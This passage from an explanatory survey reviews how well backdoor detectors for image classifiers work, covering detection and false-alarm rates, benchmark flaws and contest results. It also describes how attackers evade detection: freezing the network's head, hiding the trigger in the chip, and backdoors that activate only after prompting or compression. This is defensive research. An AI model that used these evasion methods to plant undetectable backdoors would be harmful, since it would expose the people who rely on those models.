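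The paper's main result is a detection rate of 97.17% with 0.95% false alarms on a subset of 1,200 attacked and 210 clean networks. Detection took about 1 millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. On the full set of 4,320 attacked and 382 clean networks, the detection rate was 97.22% and the false-alarm rate was 4.19%. Detection was weakest on CIFAR-10, at 66% for a small six-layer convolutional design and 80% for VGG-16. The researchers think several fully connected layers at the end of those networks spread out the traces of the attack.

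### The networks needed for calibration

Both detectors are fast to run, but setting them up requires many trained networks. HTell used 85 clean and 485 attacked networks to choose the type of random vector, the score and the threshold for each network design. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 attacked networks to select its indicators and thresholds. A new network design would require more clean and attacked networks.

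The attacks in the calibration set need not exactly match those in the test. When Yu and colleagues calibrated DFBScanner on a random half of the attack types, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90% to 88%. They also tested it without a calibration set, on mostly clean networks mixed with one, two or three attacked networks for each combination of dataset and design. The detector looked for outliers by comparing the networks with one another. It found 104 of the 108 attacked networks across the three tests and flagged at most one of the 382 clean ones in each test. A model-sharing site with many similar networks could use this approach if most of them are clean.

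### Freezing the head

An attacker who knows that the defender examines the head can train a clean network, freeze the head's weights, and then continue training only the earlier layers on the poisoned data. The next table shows the results, with changes in percentage points relative to ordinary backdoored networks.

| Detector | Dataset | Attacks detected | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attack success |
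|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| HTell | Traffic signs | 5.0% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| DFBScanner | CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | −2.7 | −9.4 |
| DFBScanner | Traffic signs | 2.5% | −2.3 | −7.9 |

The attack requires control of training, so someone who can only add images to a dataset could not use it. But both detectors are meant to check networks from strangers, who have that control.

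When Yu and colleagues moved HTell's probes one block earlier, the detection rates rose to 92.1% and 89.3%. They report no false-alarm rates for the new position. An attacker could freeze that block as well, although FreeEagle's tests suggest that this becomes harder in earlier blocks.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a test that multiplies each class's row of head weights by the weights of the first few layers and counts the unusually large entries in the result. It flags a class whose count is an outlier. The test gave the correct class a high score in many settings when the trigger was a slight warp, but in fewer when a generator computed a separate trigger for each image.

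## 2021–2026: comparisons, contests and cases the detectors miss

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the researchers who designed the detector, and they also chose the attacks, the networks and often the threshold. Tests by other people tend to show worse results, as with BARBIE.

### How researchers test their defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a "systematisation of knowledge", which is a kind of critical review, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, each with ten classes, and about 20% on the full ImageNet. A typical paper used three datasets, one to five attacks and one to three types of network, most often a ResNet. The most common attacks were the patch from *BadNets* and a blended picture, both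 from 2017.

About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Most did not discuss the defence's effect on clean models, which for a detector means its false alarms. Published detection rates are therefore usually measured on old attacks and small problems, and give little evidence of how a detector would perform on a network with hundreds of classes or against an attacker who adapts.

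Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, taking over 170 days of computing. Of the methods described in earlier sections, they tested only spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. The next table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded after the spectral signatures defense, averaged over attacks and networks. The third column is calculated for attacks that mislabel images, based on 500 genuine images per class.

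| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned images | Their share of the target class | Attack success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 33% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 500 | 50% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 83% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 95% | 95.3% |

Much of this failure was predictable. The lemma behind spectral signatures requires poisoned images to be a minority of their class, and at a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-100 they no longer are. On CIFAR-10, the same rate would make them about 9% of the class. A poisoning rate that is routine on one dataset can therefore break a method's assumptions on another, and tests on only ten classes will not reveal this.

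The researchers ran Neural Cleanse and two later detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned networks and counted how many each detector identified. The detectors found patch attacks on several types of network but missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus. Because all the networks were poisoned, the test did not measure false-alarm rates.

The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of them can perform. They also repeated one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate remaining after the defence varied widely between runs, so rankings based on single runs can be due to chance.

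### False alarms on ordinary networks

By the earlier calculation, the cut-off in Neural Cleanse should flag about 21% of clean networks with ten classes and 63% with 43.

Tests on clean networks gave similar figures. In *SecurityNet* (2023), Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of public CIFAR-10 networks and 13.7% of public networks for reading house numbers, almost none of which are likely to contain a backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), a test flagged 6 of 10 clean networks trained on the 43 German traffic signs. Ten networks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the agreement suggests that many of these alarms occur because the cut-off ignores the number of classes.

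False alarms can become less frequent as the number of classes grows. The detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) raises an alarm only when two sets of candidate classes overlap, and chance overlaps are rarer when there are more classes. It flagged 41.7% of clean networks with ten classes but 8.3% of those with 43 or 100, so the average of 25% is a poor estimate for either group.

### Triggers that are hard to see but easy to find in the features

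A trigger that people don't notice can still leave traces in the network. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces of ten attacks in pixels, features and weights. They measured how much the trigger changes an image's pixels and how far the features of poisoned or triggered images lie from those of clean ones. In the weights, they looked for channels (groups of neurons that share weights) that react unusually strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

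The main comparison covered 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet-18 networks. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the traces from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The table gives the average ranks for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Slight warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
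| Adaptive patch of Qi and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive blend of Qi and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Clean-label attack (Narcissus) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Clean-label attack with control of training (Grond) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Reducing the number of colours changes the pixels least, but it leaves nearly as large a trace in the features as an ordinary patch does. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, its mean squared change to the pixels was 29 times smaller than the patch's. The silhouette scores were 0.50 for the reduced colours, 0.51 for the patch and 0.38 for the slight warp.

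Across all 76 combinations, the rank correlation between traces in the pixels and traces in the features was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.24. A trigger's invisibility is therefore almost no help in predicting whether feature-based detection will work. No attack had the smallest trace in all three places.

The adaptive patch left the smallest trace in the features, but it succeeded at least 60% of the time in only two of its eight settings. It worked on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned, where 13 of 15 networks had attack success rates of at least 80% and silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20. The lowest score among 28 networks with ordinary attacks was 0.37. Those attacks poisoned 5% of the images, which explains part of the gap, since an ordinary blended-picture attack scored 0.28 with 0.3% poisoned.

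A defender could miss the poison even when the silhouette score is high. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the scores knowing which images were poisoned, and they used a two-dimensional map of the features that does not preserve distances, so the scores can't be compared with the thresholds Chen and colleagues proposed for activation clustering. The attacks used a single target class and images from every other class, so the study does not cover source-specific triggers.

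### The Rayan contest and its cut-off of 0.08

The Rayan AI Contest, hosted by Sharif University of Technology, tested detection on networks that the entrants had not trained. Teams had to sort hidden networks into clean and backdoored, using clean images amounting to 1% of the training set and one minute of computing per network. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won the contest overall, across three unrelated tasks. That entry came second in backdoor detection, with 78% accuracy against 79% for the first-place entry.

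The team started from MM-BD, which they say reaches about 60% accuracy, far below the rates in the MM-BD paper and not much better than guessing if half of the networks were clean. For each class, they searched for the early-layer activations, rather than the image, that give it the largest score, starting from the activations of real images. They then fitted an exponential distribution to all the class scores except the largest, and flagged a network if the largest score had a p-value below 0.08.

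If the exponential distribution starts at zero, it has one parameter, its mean m. The chance that a single score is at least r is then e^(−r/m), so the rule becomes

p = e^(−r_max/m) < 0.08, or r_max > 2.53 × m

where m is the average of the other scores. In this form, the rule flags any network whose largest class score is more than about two and a half times the average of the rest.

The figure of 0.08 would be a false-alarm rate only if the p-values were correct. If the scores of a clean ten-class network were independent and exponential, the largest would exceed 2.53 times the average of the other nine in about 84% of clean networks. Raising the distribution to a power to allow for the number of classes, as MM-BD does, would reduce this to about 23%, still nearly three times the nominal 8%. The rest of the error arises because the fit leaves out the largest score without the correction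 that PT-RED makes for its class pairs.

An entry that flagged 84% of clean networks could have reached 78% accuracy only if about three-quarters or more of the test networks were backdoored. More likely, the scores of clean networks vary much less than an exponential distribution implies. Nafisi and colleagues tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored networks. That is a sensible way to win a contest, but it makes 0.08 a tuned setting with no known false-alarm rate, and a different kind of network could need a different setting.

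The contest measured only accuracy, which does not show the false-alarm rate. If half of the networks were clean, an entry could score 78% by catching every backdoor and flagging 44% of the clean networks, or by catching 56% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Entrants also did not have to identify the target class.

### When the network under test holds no active backdoor

Post-training detectors are designed on the assumption that the network they examine is the one that will misbehave. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack that splits the backdoor between the network and the chip that runs it. The network sent at most 0.6% of triggered images to the target class without the altered chip, and 93% to 100% with it. Neural Cleanse and MNTD (a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks) examined only the network and caught none of these attacks on four datasets.

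Neural Cleanse fails because the trigger changes no prediction until the chip acts. Any detector that examines only the network's outputs would face the same problem. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that a defence would need to check the manufactured chip and monitor the model while it runs.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in a pretrained network that becomes active only when a customer adapts the network to a new task. The customer keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels around each image. Scanning the network before this step tests it in a form that nobody will use.

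The published tests do not show how much this dormancy helps the attacker, because the researchers ran the detectors after adding the prompt. Neural Cleanse still missed all six attacked CIFAR-10 networks, scoring them between 1.03 and 1.45, below its cut-off of 2. ABS also missed all six. For four of the networks, at most 40% of MNTD's 50 classifiers raised an alarm, and for the other two at least 98% did.

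Neural Cleanse failed on three of the six networks for a familiar reason. The attack moved images of each class to the next one, as in an all-to-all attack, so no single class should stand out. The other three networks had one target class, and the experiments do not show why it was not an outlier. Scores for clean networks with prompts would have helped, since the prompt itself may change the size of the patch each class needs.

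Compression can also activate a backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, the attacker prepares a network so that the backdoor appears when the customer shrinks it to save memory or computing time. When the researchers scanned the compressed networks with false alarms limited to 10%, average detection rates were only 17% to 35%, depending on the kind of compression and the version of the attack.

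### What a fair test needs

A detector's false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate, and measuring it takes many clean networks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 clean networks with no false alarms. These networks should differ in architecture and training, since a defender rarely knows how the supplier trained a network.

The networks used to set a detector's threshold must also be separate from those used to test it. Reese and colleagues describe how contest teams in the TrojAI programme submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden networks, so the teams could not tune their detectors on the test networks.

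Comparisons between detectors should use the same measured false-alarm rate. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) set Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and UMD to a nominal rate of 5%, but adjusted the thresholds of ABS and K-Arm to keep their actual rate at 5%. The actual rate of a detector set to a nominal 5% can be much higher or lower, so differences in the reported detection rates partly reflect how cautious each threshold is.

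The test should also vary the number of classes, with separate results for small and large problems. It should include two-class networks because PT-RED cannot fit its null distribution to them. Problems with 100 classes or more would expose cut-offs that are not adjusted for the number of scores.

The attacks should include source-specific ones, with correctly labelled triggered images from other classes to limit the trigger's effect on those classes. Without those images, a detector that assumes every class is a source can succeed by accident. The test also needs several poisoning rates, stated as shares of both the target class and the whole training set.

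Detecting a backdoor, identifying its target class and identifying its source classes need separate scores. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* had one track for detecting backdoored networks and another for predicting the target label, but none for the source. Scoring source predictions requires a rule for classes that the attacker didn't poison but the trigger still affects. If an attacker poisoned only automobiles but the trigger also works on 90% of ships, a detector that answers "ship" misidentifies the poisoned class but correctly warns that ship images are at risk. Reporting both the source classes the attacker chose and the share of each class that the trigger sends to the target would let readers judge a prediction by either standard.
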